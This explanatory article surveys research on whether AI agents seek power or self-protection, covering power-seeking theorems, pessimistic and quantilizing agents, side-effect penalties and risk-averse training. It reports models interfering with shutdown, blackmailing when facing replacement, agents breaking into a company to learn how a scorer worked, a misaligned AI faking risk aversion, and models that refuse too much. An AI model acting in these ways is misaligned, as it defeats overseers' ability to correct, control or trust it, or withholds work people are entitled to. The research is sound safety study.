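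Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and that the agent can stay in a state indefinitely. If only one state is available, it can expect a reward of 1/2 per step. If it can choose the better of two, it can expect 2/3, and with three it can expect 3/4, so having more options gives it more power.

The theorems about what agents will do depend on rearranging rewards. Suppose an agent can let people switch it off, or stay on and settle in state A or state B. The rewards for these three endings are 3, 2 and 1, which can be assigned in six ways. Being off has the highest reward in two of them, and in the other four the agent should stay on. If there were 99 states to settle in instead of two, being off would be best in one case in 100.

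Turner and colleagues prove much more general results of this kind. For instance, an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run will tend to avoid any single state it could never leave. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score, make it best not to let the ghosts kill the player. "Most" here means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour staying alive as favour dying.

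More power is not always better for an agent, though. In one of their examples, one route gives access to three final states and another to only two of them. The first route provides more power, 3/4 against 2/3, but with random rewards it is the best choice only a third of the time, because it is a detour unless the agent's favourite state is the one the other route cannot reach.

Turner and colleagues' results cover agents that act optimally, but real systems rarely do, and in most real tasks the agent can observe only part of the situation. They write that they have not proved that superintelligent machines will seek power, and they only conjecture that such machines would gather resources at the expense of others. Later work extended the theorems to some agents that do not act optimally and to some that learn their goals.

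A bigger limitation for the threat-priority argument is that an optimal agent in this model acts as though it knew every state and every route between them. It therefore faces no unknown threats, and the theorems cannot show that it should search for them. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues consider agents that do not yet know all the routes. These agents gain power by learning more, which gives some support to exploration. But their reason to explore is that it may lead to more reward, so exploration does not take priority over reward.

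### How much do the theorems predict?

Thorstad objects that engineers could satisfy the theorems with a trick. They could replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. In each one it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has four states, and A and B are the only others, then Dreamland contains the best state for four out of every six arrangements of the rewards, so most agents should now choose it.

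If this works, the danger is easy to solve. If it fails, because a clever agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do. The rule of ignoring small probabilities has the same weakness.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging rewards shows much about real agents. He would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. Swapping the values he places on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Similarly, an AI's goals depend on its training, and developers do not choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but say it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems cannot settle this disagreement because it is about how well training works.

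Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that a rational agent whose basic desires are chosen at random will be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its desires. This modestly supports the threat-priority argument, since protection often leaves less to chance, but a bias only makes a choice more likely. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with, and that showing that AI will seek power in a troubling way requires further assumptions about what it wants.

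*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more sympathetic to convergence and defends the view that power is a convergent goal. But it also proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal gives a complete ranking of an agent's options. A machine built to make paperclips and one built to make paper cups may both prefer a factory with a lock to one without. But they will disagree about whether a well-guarded paperclip factory is better than a poorly guarded cup factory. Safety therefore cannot settle every choice for every agent, although the threat-priority argument requires it to.

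The same paper argues that convergence better predicts the behaviour of agents that can gain absolute or nearly absolute power. This makes sense, because the cup-making machine should choose even the paperclip factory if the factory comes with control of the whole world. Instrumental convergence is therefore most worrying for very capable systems with few checks on them, although they too would want power as a means to their goals.

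### A task that is never certainly finished

The closest serious counterpart to the threat-priority argument is a case in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI has the modest goal of making exactly one million paperclips. It makes them and stops. But it cannot be completely certain that it has succeeded, because it may have miscounted, some of the paperclips may be faulty, or its memories may be false. So it counts them again, inspects each one repeatedly and builds more and more computers to look for mistakes it may have overlooked, until it has taken over everything within reach.

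The arithmetic supports Bostrom. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and the AI's credence that it has failed is one in a million. If it stops, its expected utility is 0.999999. If another count, with any repairs it leads to, would cut the chance of failure to one in ten million, the AI's expected utility would rise to 0.9999999. Each further count would add a smaller amount, but always more than zero, and nothing in the AI's goal weighs against further checking.

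Bostrom's example resembles the threat-priority argument in that an agent acts on a tiny doubt that no amount of checking removes. But the example depends on a special kind of goal, one that gives the AI no credit for doing anything else with its resources, just as the museum guard had no use for money she did not spend on locks. A machine that wanted as many paperclips as possible would return to production once another check would save fewer paperclips than it could make with the same resources. Bostrom's AI also knows what it is worried about and has ways to make that outcome less likely. Everything it does is for the sake of the million paperclips, so protection has not become its goal.

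One possible remedy is to widen the target, say to any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000. Bostrom replies that the AI would keep checking because it would still have some doubt about whether it had hit the target. He is right, because a wider target reduces this doubt without removing it.

Another remedy is to change how the AI chooses plans. It could satisfice, as Herbert Simon recommended, and accept the first plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. Bostrom objects that the first plan it thinks of might be to make success as likely as possible, which would pass the test and lead to the same endless checking. This shows that satisficing could fail, but not that it usually would. If the AI considers plans in order of the resources they use, it will reach "build one small factory" long before "use everything". The result therefore depends on the order in which the AI considers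 plans, which satisficing does not specify.

A deadline would help in a different way. If the goal is to have a million paperclips in a certain box at noon on Friday, nothing the AI does on Saturday can change whether it succeeded. But the AI might still doubt that its clock is right, and it could use far too many resources before Friday.

The expected-value calculation suggests a more direct solution, which is to build a penalty for checking into the goal. Suppose each count carries a penalty of one hundred-millionth of the value of the task. The first recount reduces the chance of failure by 9 in 10 million and the second by 9 in 100 million, so both are worth doing. The third would reduce it by only 9 in a billion, which is less than the penalty, so the AI should stop after two. All the checks together can't reduce the chance of failure by more than the one in a million that the AI started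 with, so even a small penalty is enough to end them. However, the penalty has to cover everything people care about, because if it applied only to counting, the AI could build computers instead.

### When protection replaces the goal

According to the threat-priority argument, protection will replace a machine's original goal, but instrumental convergence supports protection only as a means to that goal. A paperclip maximiser that spent all its time on protection would make no paperclips. It would do better to make one first and then spend the rest of time on protection, and usually better still to keep making them.

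Even so, an agent could put off its goal forever while still wanting it. Suppose a machine's resources grow by 5 per cent a year, and it can turn them all into paperclips whenever it likes. Each year it can get more paperclips by waiting another year, but if it always waits, it gets none. It faces the same problem as the guard who kept adding digits to her order for locks.

A risk of ruin gives this machine a reason to start sooner. If r is the yearly chance that it will lose everything, each unit of its resources is worth

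(1 − r) × 1.05

units if it waits a year. That is more than 1 only if r is below about 4.8 per cent. If the machine believes that unknown threats make the risk higher than this, and it cannot reduce them, it should make its paperclips now. An agent that fears it may not survive can therefore have more reason to pursue its goal immediately, not less.

Training could make protection a final goal even if rationality does not require it. Thorstad describes an AI agent trained to open chests with keys. It also came to value collecting keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Likewise, a system that did well in training by protecting itself could come to value protection for its own sake. But this would result from its training, and would not show that every intelligent agent must come to value protection.

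### Do current models protect themselves?

Some experiments suggest that AI models will act to avoid shutdown, at least in artificial situations. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) found that several leading models sometimes interfered with a shutdown so that they could finish a simple task. In some versions of the experiment, they did so up to 97 per cent of the time. Models sometimes interfered even when explicitly instructed not to, although the rate depended heavily on the wording of the instructions.

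One explanation is that the models were trying to finish the task and misjudged which instruction mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) tested this in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and found that the resistance disappeared when they made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the task. This counts against a strong drive to survive in the models they tested. But ambiguity does not explain every result, since Schlatter and colleagues still found resistance in some models under explicit instructions. A model that resists shutdown to finish its work is also doing roughly what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, even if it places no value on its own survival.

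Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how models respond to replacement as well as shutdown. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), they report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs of a fictional scenario in which it faced replacement and its goal conflicted with its employer's. Models from other companies also did so at high rates. Some models behaved harmfully when they faced only replacement, and some when they faced only a conflict of goals, so self-protection cannot explain all of the harmful behaviour.

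The scenario left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, which may have suggested that blackmail was expected. Whether they took the scenario to be real also mattered. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55 per cent of runs when it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent when it stated that the situation was a test.

Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* (2026) that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 had never used blackmail in this evaluation. The company suspects that the earlier behaviour came largely from internet text portraying AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. If so, the models were imitating a familiar character rather than reasoning that they should survive. The zero rate may partly reflect models' growing ability to recognise tests. But if rationality alone required self-protection, it would be odd for more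 capable models to show less of it after different training.

A model's statements about itself are weaker evidence than its behaviour. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This shows that the model could recognise the moral problem, but not how it would act if it could carry out such a plan.

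AI agents can also cause serious harm for reasons other than survival. During a security evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to protect themselves.

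## Can an AI be cautious about the unknown without being ruled by caution?

Developers can forbid an AI agent to break into other companies, but they can't write a rule against a failure that nobody has imagined. According to the threat-priority argument, the agent should therefore find and remove such dangers. An agent can also be cautious by avoiding actions that have never been tried. This doesn't require it to search for threats, and if it stays close to what has already proved safe, it won't interfere with most of the world.

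Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, formally define an agent with this kind of caution and prove theorems about it. Their idealised agent has unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it, but the theorems show what such caution could achieve and what its drawbacks would be.

### How the pessimistic agent chooses

The agent tries to earn rewards, which are numbers between 0 and 1. It has a list of world-models, each of which predicts what it will observe and earn after any series of actions. It can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. At each step, it does the following:

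1. It updates its credence in every world-model by Bayes' theorem.
2. It collects models, starting with the most probable, until their credences add up to more than β (beta), a number between 0 and 1 that its designers choose.
3. It works out how much reward each possible policy would earn under each collected model, counting later rewards for less. The lowest result is the policy's pessimistic value.
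4. It finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
5. It decides whether to follow this policy or defer to the mentor. To do so, it draws one world-model and one theory of the mentor's behaviour at random, in proportion to its credences, and calculates what the mentor would earn if both were correct. It defers if this beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the best pessimistic value is zero.

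Steps 3 and 4 are maxmin expected utility, applied to a set of models that depends on the agent's credences.

### Three models and two actions

Suppose an agent has three world-models and must choose between a routine act and a novel one:

| | Model 1 (credence 0.90) | Model 2 (credence 0.07) | Model 3 (credence 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine act | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Novel act | 10 | 8 | −100 |

(Adding 100 to every number and dividing by 110 would fit them to Cohen and Hutter's scale without changing any choice.) The novel act has an expected value of

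0.90 × 10 + 0.07 × 8 + 0.03 × (−100) = 6.56

so an agent that maximises expected value should choose it over the routine act, which is worth 5. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 agrees. It collects the first two models, whose credences add up to 0.97, and the worst result of the novel act under these is 8. With β = 0.98, it has to include the third model as well. The worst result is then −100, and it chooses the routine act.

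An agent with β below the cut-off of 0.97 ignores the third model, however bad its prediction. If the possible loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the novel act would have an expected value of about −20. An agent with β = 0.95 would still choose it. A pessimistic agent can therefore take risks that an ordinary maximiser of expected value would refuse.

The agent also shares a problem with the rule of ignoring small probabilities. Suppose it replaces the second model with seven more detailed versions, each with a credence of 0.01 and each predicting 8 for the novel act. The dangerous model is now the second most probable, so the agent with β = 0.95 includes it and switches to the routine act, even though nothing about the danger has changed.

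The cautious agent can learn from the mentor. With β = 0.98, the agent's pessimistic value is only 5. If it expects the mentor to take the novel act and earn 10, it will sometimes defer. If the mentor then does so, the result refutes the third model, and the agent can take the act itself next time.

### Why it respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem is about events that have never happened. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause such an event unless the mentor has caused it first. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent or even think of it.

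The proof depends on a copy of the true world-model that makes the same predictions until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Before the event, no observation can favour one model over the other, so Bayesian updating leaves the ratio of the agent's credences in them unchanged. If β is high enough, the copy stays among the models that the agent collects. Any action that would cause the event then has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent will choose another action if it finds one with a positive pessimistic value, and otherwise it will defer.

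The probability that the agent respects the precedent throughout its life is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

where w is its initial credence in the doomed copy. The remaining risk comes from misleading evidence, which could lower the agent's credence in the true model, and with it the doomed copy, until the copy drops out of the set. If w is one in a million and the designers want a failure rate of at most 1 per cent, β has to be at least 0.99999999. The formula gives no guarantee at all for β = 0.95. Designers could let the agent watch the mentor for a long time first, which should raise its credence in the true model and therefore in the copy.

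The theorem requires that the agent's list cont ​ain every world-model that a computer could run within certain limits on time and memory, and that the true world be one of these. It also requires that a computer be able to check, within related limits, whether an action causes the event. More complicated events require a higher β. An action that leads to disaster years later also counts as an event, but it may be much harder to check for than the disaster itself.

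This kind of caution reduces the incentive to seize power. Cohen and Hutter imagine an agent in Oxford with two theories of its reward. The reward depends either on how satisfied its operators are or on which keys somebody presses on a certain keyboard. An agent confident enough in the keyboard theory might take over the world to make sure that nobody else could touch the keys. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would also consider the satisfaction theory, under which a takeover would earn very little. It therefore has a reason not to seize control, even though instrumental convergence gives many agents a reason to do so.

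### Matching the mentor

An agent could avoid every unprecedented event by doing nothing, so Cohen and Hutter also prove two results about their agent's usefulness. With probability 1, its policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's in the long run, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero. The proofs assume that the agent's models include the true world, that its theories about the mentor include the mentor's real policy, and that actual rewards never fall below some fixed positive number.

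The agent can do better than the mentor. In one example, choosing heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor decides by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, whatever β is. But these results are about an endless future and include no deadline by which the agent must match the mentor. Cohen and Hutter explain that some bounds of this kind are impossible for agents in general environments, because one mistake may trap the agent permanently.

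Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, model an agent that can ask a mentor for help. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the agent has to maximise the product of all the payoffs. They prove that in general an agent either keeps asking for help or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often and still avoid catastrophe almost as well as the mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also considers a version in which the agent limits the total irreversible damage instead of the chance of a single disaster.

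### Whose unknown unknowns?

The "unknown unknowns" in the title of Cohen and Hutter's paper are dangers unknown only to the designers. The agent already has a model of every danger the theorem covers. An agent that is unaware of a danger has no such model, and no value of β can make it consider one.

Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by giving the agent an enormous list of world-models, such as all those that a computer program could express. No real machine could go through such a list. A practical version would need a shorter one, and its designers could no longer be sure that it included the true world or its doomed copies.

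The choice of β creates another difficulty, which Cohen himself raised in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), a forum post that introduces the paper. He wrote that he was unsure how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism that people could trust to be safe. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting for itself, and it is less likely to do better than a human. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah commented on the post that if β is high enough for people to be confident the agent is safe, the agent may always defer and so be of no use.

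This is consistent with the theorem that deferral fades, because the theorem sets no limit on how long the fading takes. An agent that still defers on nearly every decision after a thousand years would satisfy it. Complete pessimism, which means considering every model however improbable, can do more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which extreme pessimism of this kind did so.

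### When the routine is dangerous

The pessimistic agent is suspicious of new events whether they are good or bad, since the first use of a vaccine is as unprecedented as the first use of a new weapon. A reader of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* called the agent an interesting sort of conservative that "cannot be roused to (extreme) action by extreme circumstance".

Suppose an asteroid is approaching and the agent could try to deflect it, which nobody has done before with an asteroid of this size. The credences are the same as before, but carrying on as usual is now disastrous:

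| | Model 1 (0.90) | Model 2 (0.07) | Model 3 (0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as usual | −90 | −90 | −90 |
| Deflect the asteroid | 10 | 8 | −100 |

With β = 0.98, the agent prefers to carry on, because −90 is better than −100. It accepts a guaranteed disaster to avoid a 3 per cent chance of a slightly worse one.

The mentor may prevent the disaster. If the agent expects the mentor to deflect the asteroid, it also expects the mentor to do far better than −90, so it has a strong tendency to defer. But this works only if the mentor understands the threat and can act in time. Cohen and Hutter also prove that, under similar conditions, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never do anything that the mentor would never do. So if the mentor is too timid to deflect the asteroid, the agent probably won't deflect it either.

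### Choosing at random from the better plans

In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a simpler kind of cautious agent called a quantilizer, which picks a plan at random from among the better ones instead of looking for the best. It starts with a base distribution, which gives each plan a probability, such as the chance that a human worker would choose it. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formally defines how the agent chooses. It ranks the plans by expected utility, keeps the top share q of the base distribution, and draws a plan from that share in proportion to the base probabilities.

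Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans and q is 1 per cent. The quantilizer picks one of the top ten at random. If one of the 1,000 looks excellent but would cause a catastrophe, an agent that maximises expected utility might always choose it, while the quantilizer would choose it at most one time in ten. In general, a quantilizer makes no plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution.

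*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) derives a similar guarantee for an agent whose rewards may be wrong. If 100 states appear to earn at least 0.9 and 4 of them really earn nothing, an agent that chooses among them at random earns at least

(1 − 4/100) × 0.9 = 0.864

on average. An agent that goes to the state with the highest apparent reward may earn nothing.

The quantilizer doesn't need a model of the danger, so this protection covers some failures that nobody has imagined. But it works only if such failures are rare in the base distribution. If the base distribution gives every possible plan equal probability, it reflects no human caution. The power-seeking results in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) apply to quantilizers with such a base distribution.

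This design can fail against threats that need an unusual response. Suppose only one worker in 10,000 would think of the plan that would stop a new epidemic. With q at 1 per cent, the quantilizer chooses this plan at most one time in 100, even if it ranks the plan best. The designers could raise that chance by lowering q, but the limit on catastrophic plans would weaken by the same factor.

### Penalties for side effects

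AI agents often make changes that nobody asked for. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised side effects in 15.2 per cent of runs. They also occurred in 12.8 per cent of the runs in which the agent achieved its goal.

One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty for such changes from the agent's reward. It is hard to list every change that matters, so Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a general measure called attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, and the penalty depends on how much an action alters the agent's ability to achieve them. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the formula for the adjusted reward as

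R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, a₀).

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could achieve auxiliary goal i after taking that action, a₀ is a baseline action such as doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a delivery robot has two auxiliary goals, stacking boxes and painting a wall, and could achieve 10 units of each if it did nothing for now. The direct route earns 10 but knocks over the paint, which lowers the second number to 2. A detour earns 9 and lowers each number by 0.25. With λ = 5, the adjusted rewards are

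direct route: 10 − 5 × 8/20 = 8

detour: 9 − 5 × 0.5/20 = 8.875

so the robot takes the detour, although nobody told it to be careful with the paint.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages the robot from taking over the warehouse to make itself safer, as a threat minimiser might. But it also discourages some rescues. Suppose a fire breaks out and the robot can only put it out now. The robot will be able to achieve 10 units of each auxiliary goal if it puts out the fire, but only 1 if it does nothing. The penalty for acting is 5 × 18/2 = 45, so the robot lets the warehouse burn unless the reward for saving it is above 45. Designers could compare each action with the past instead of with inaction, but then the robot would have a reason to undo harmless changes that people make.

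*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a more direct penalty on groups of AI agents that do favours for one another. Some of the favours are traps that could damage the work of an absent team. Penalising agents for harming that team cut the rate of harm among these favours from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent, but the agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5 per cent instead of 77.5. The results were different when agents received automatic reports of the errors they had caused, and suggested that agents can keep helping if they learn to do so more safely. Such reports can prevent an agent from repeating a mistake, but they can't prevent a first mistake that is irreversible.

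### Training models to be risk-averse

Some recent proposals try to change what an AI wants instead of restricting what it may do. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources such as money and computing power. The main aim is to make it possible to pay an AI with bad goals not to rebel. In the version it recommends, the utility of having w dollars is

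u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α measures the degree of risk aversion. This never rises above 1, so an enormous fortune is worth hardly more to the AI than a modest one.

Suppose α is 0.01 and the AI thinks a rebellion is equally likely to win it the universe or leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that people would keep a promise to pay it. An offer of $394 is then enough to make it cooperate. An AI that valued every extra dollar equally would want more than half the universe.

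The offer works only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, so it would not restrain an AI that was nearly certain of winning. Too much risk aversion is also a problem, because an AI with α = 0.1 would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394.

This form of caution concerns the AI's own resources, not new events. An AI could be cautious about its own pay and still take bold action against a pandemic on behalf of the people it works for. Forethought argues that risk-averse AIs could therefore be about as useful as others. But training an AI to be cautious with its own resources may also make it cautious when it acts for others. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, trained four models to behave like a character who is "risk-averse, not timid". In the two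 models from Google's Gemma family, the risk aversion spread strongly to decisions about computing time and more weakly to decisions about saving lives and about a user's money. A model that prefers a near-certain rescue of a few people to a good chance of saving many may give bad advice in an emergency.

One of their test questions shows how close this preference can come to threat minimisation. An AI with $70,000 chooses between two gambles:

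| | Chance of losing everything | Otherwise gains | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 14% | $28,000 | $14,280 |
| Option B | 22% | $890,000 | $678,800 |

With α = 0.01, having nothing is worth 0 and any large sum is worth almost exactly 1. Option A is worth about 0.86 and option B about 0.78, so the intended answer is A. At these stakes the AI chooses like the museum guard, who cared only about the chance of keeping her painting.

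The training also had unintended effects. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every question in a test of close decisions. All four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which could make an agent less willing to prepare for distant threats.

Developers can safely train a model only on small stakes, so its risk aversion has to carry over to much larger ones. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model on low-stakes gambles and then offered it astronomically large ones. The most successful training raised the share of cases in which it chose the safe, cooperative option from 2 per cent to about 70 per cent. They conclude that this is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. Such a model would need other safeguards, and a misaligned AI might also pretend to be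 risk-averse during training.

Without such training, recent models seem to be moving towards judging gambles by expected value alone. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth about 7.6 guaranteed tokens, and GPT-5.6 about 9.5, close to the average payout of 10. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 very often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues worry that the newest models are heading towards either refusing too much or ignoring everything except the numbers. Their gambles all had even odds, so these models' response to a very small chance of an extreme loss remains untested.
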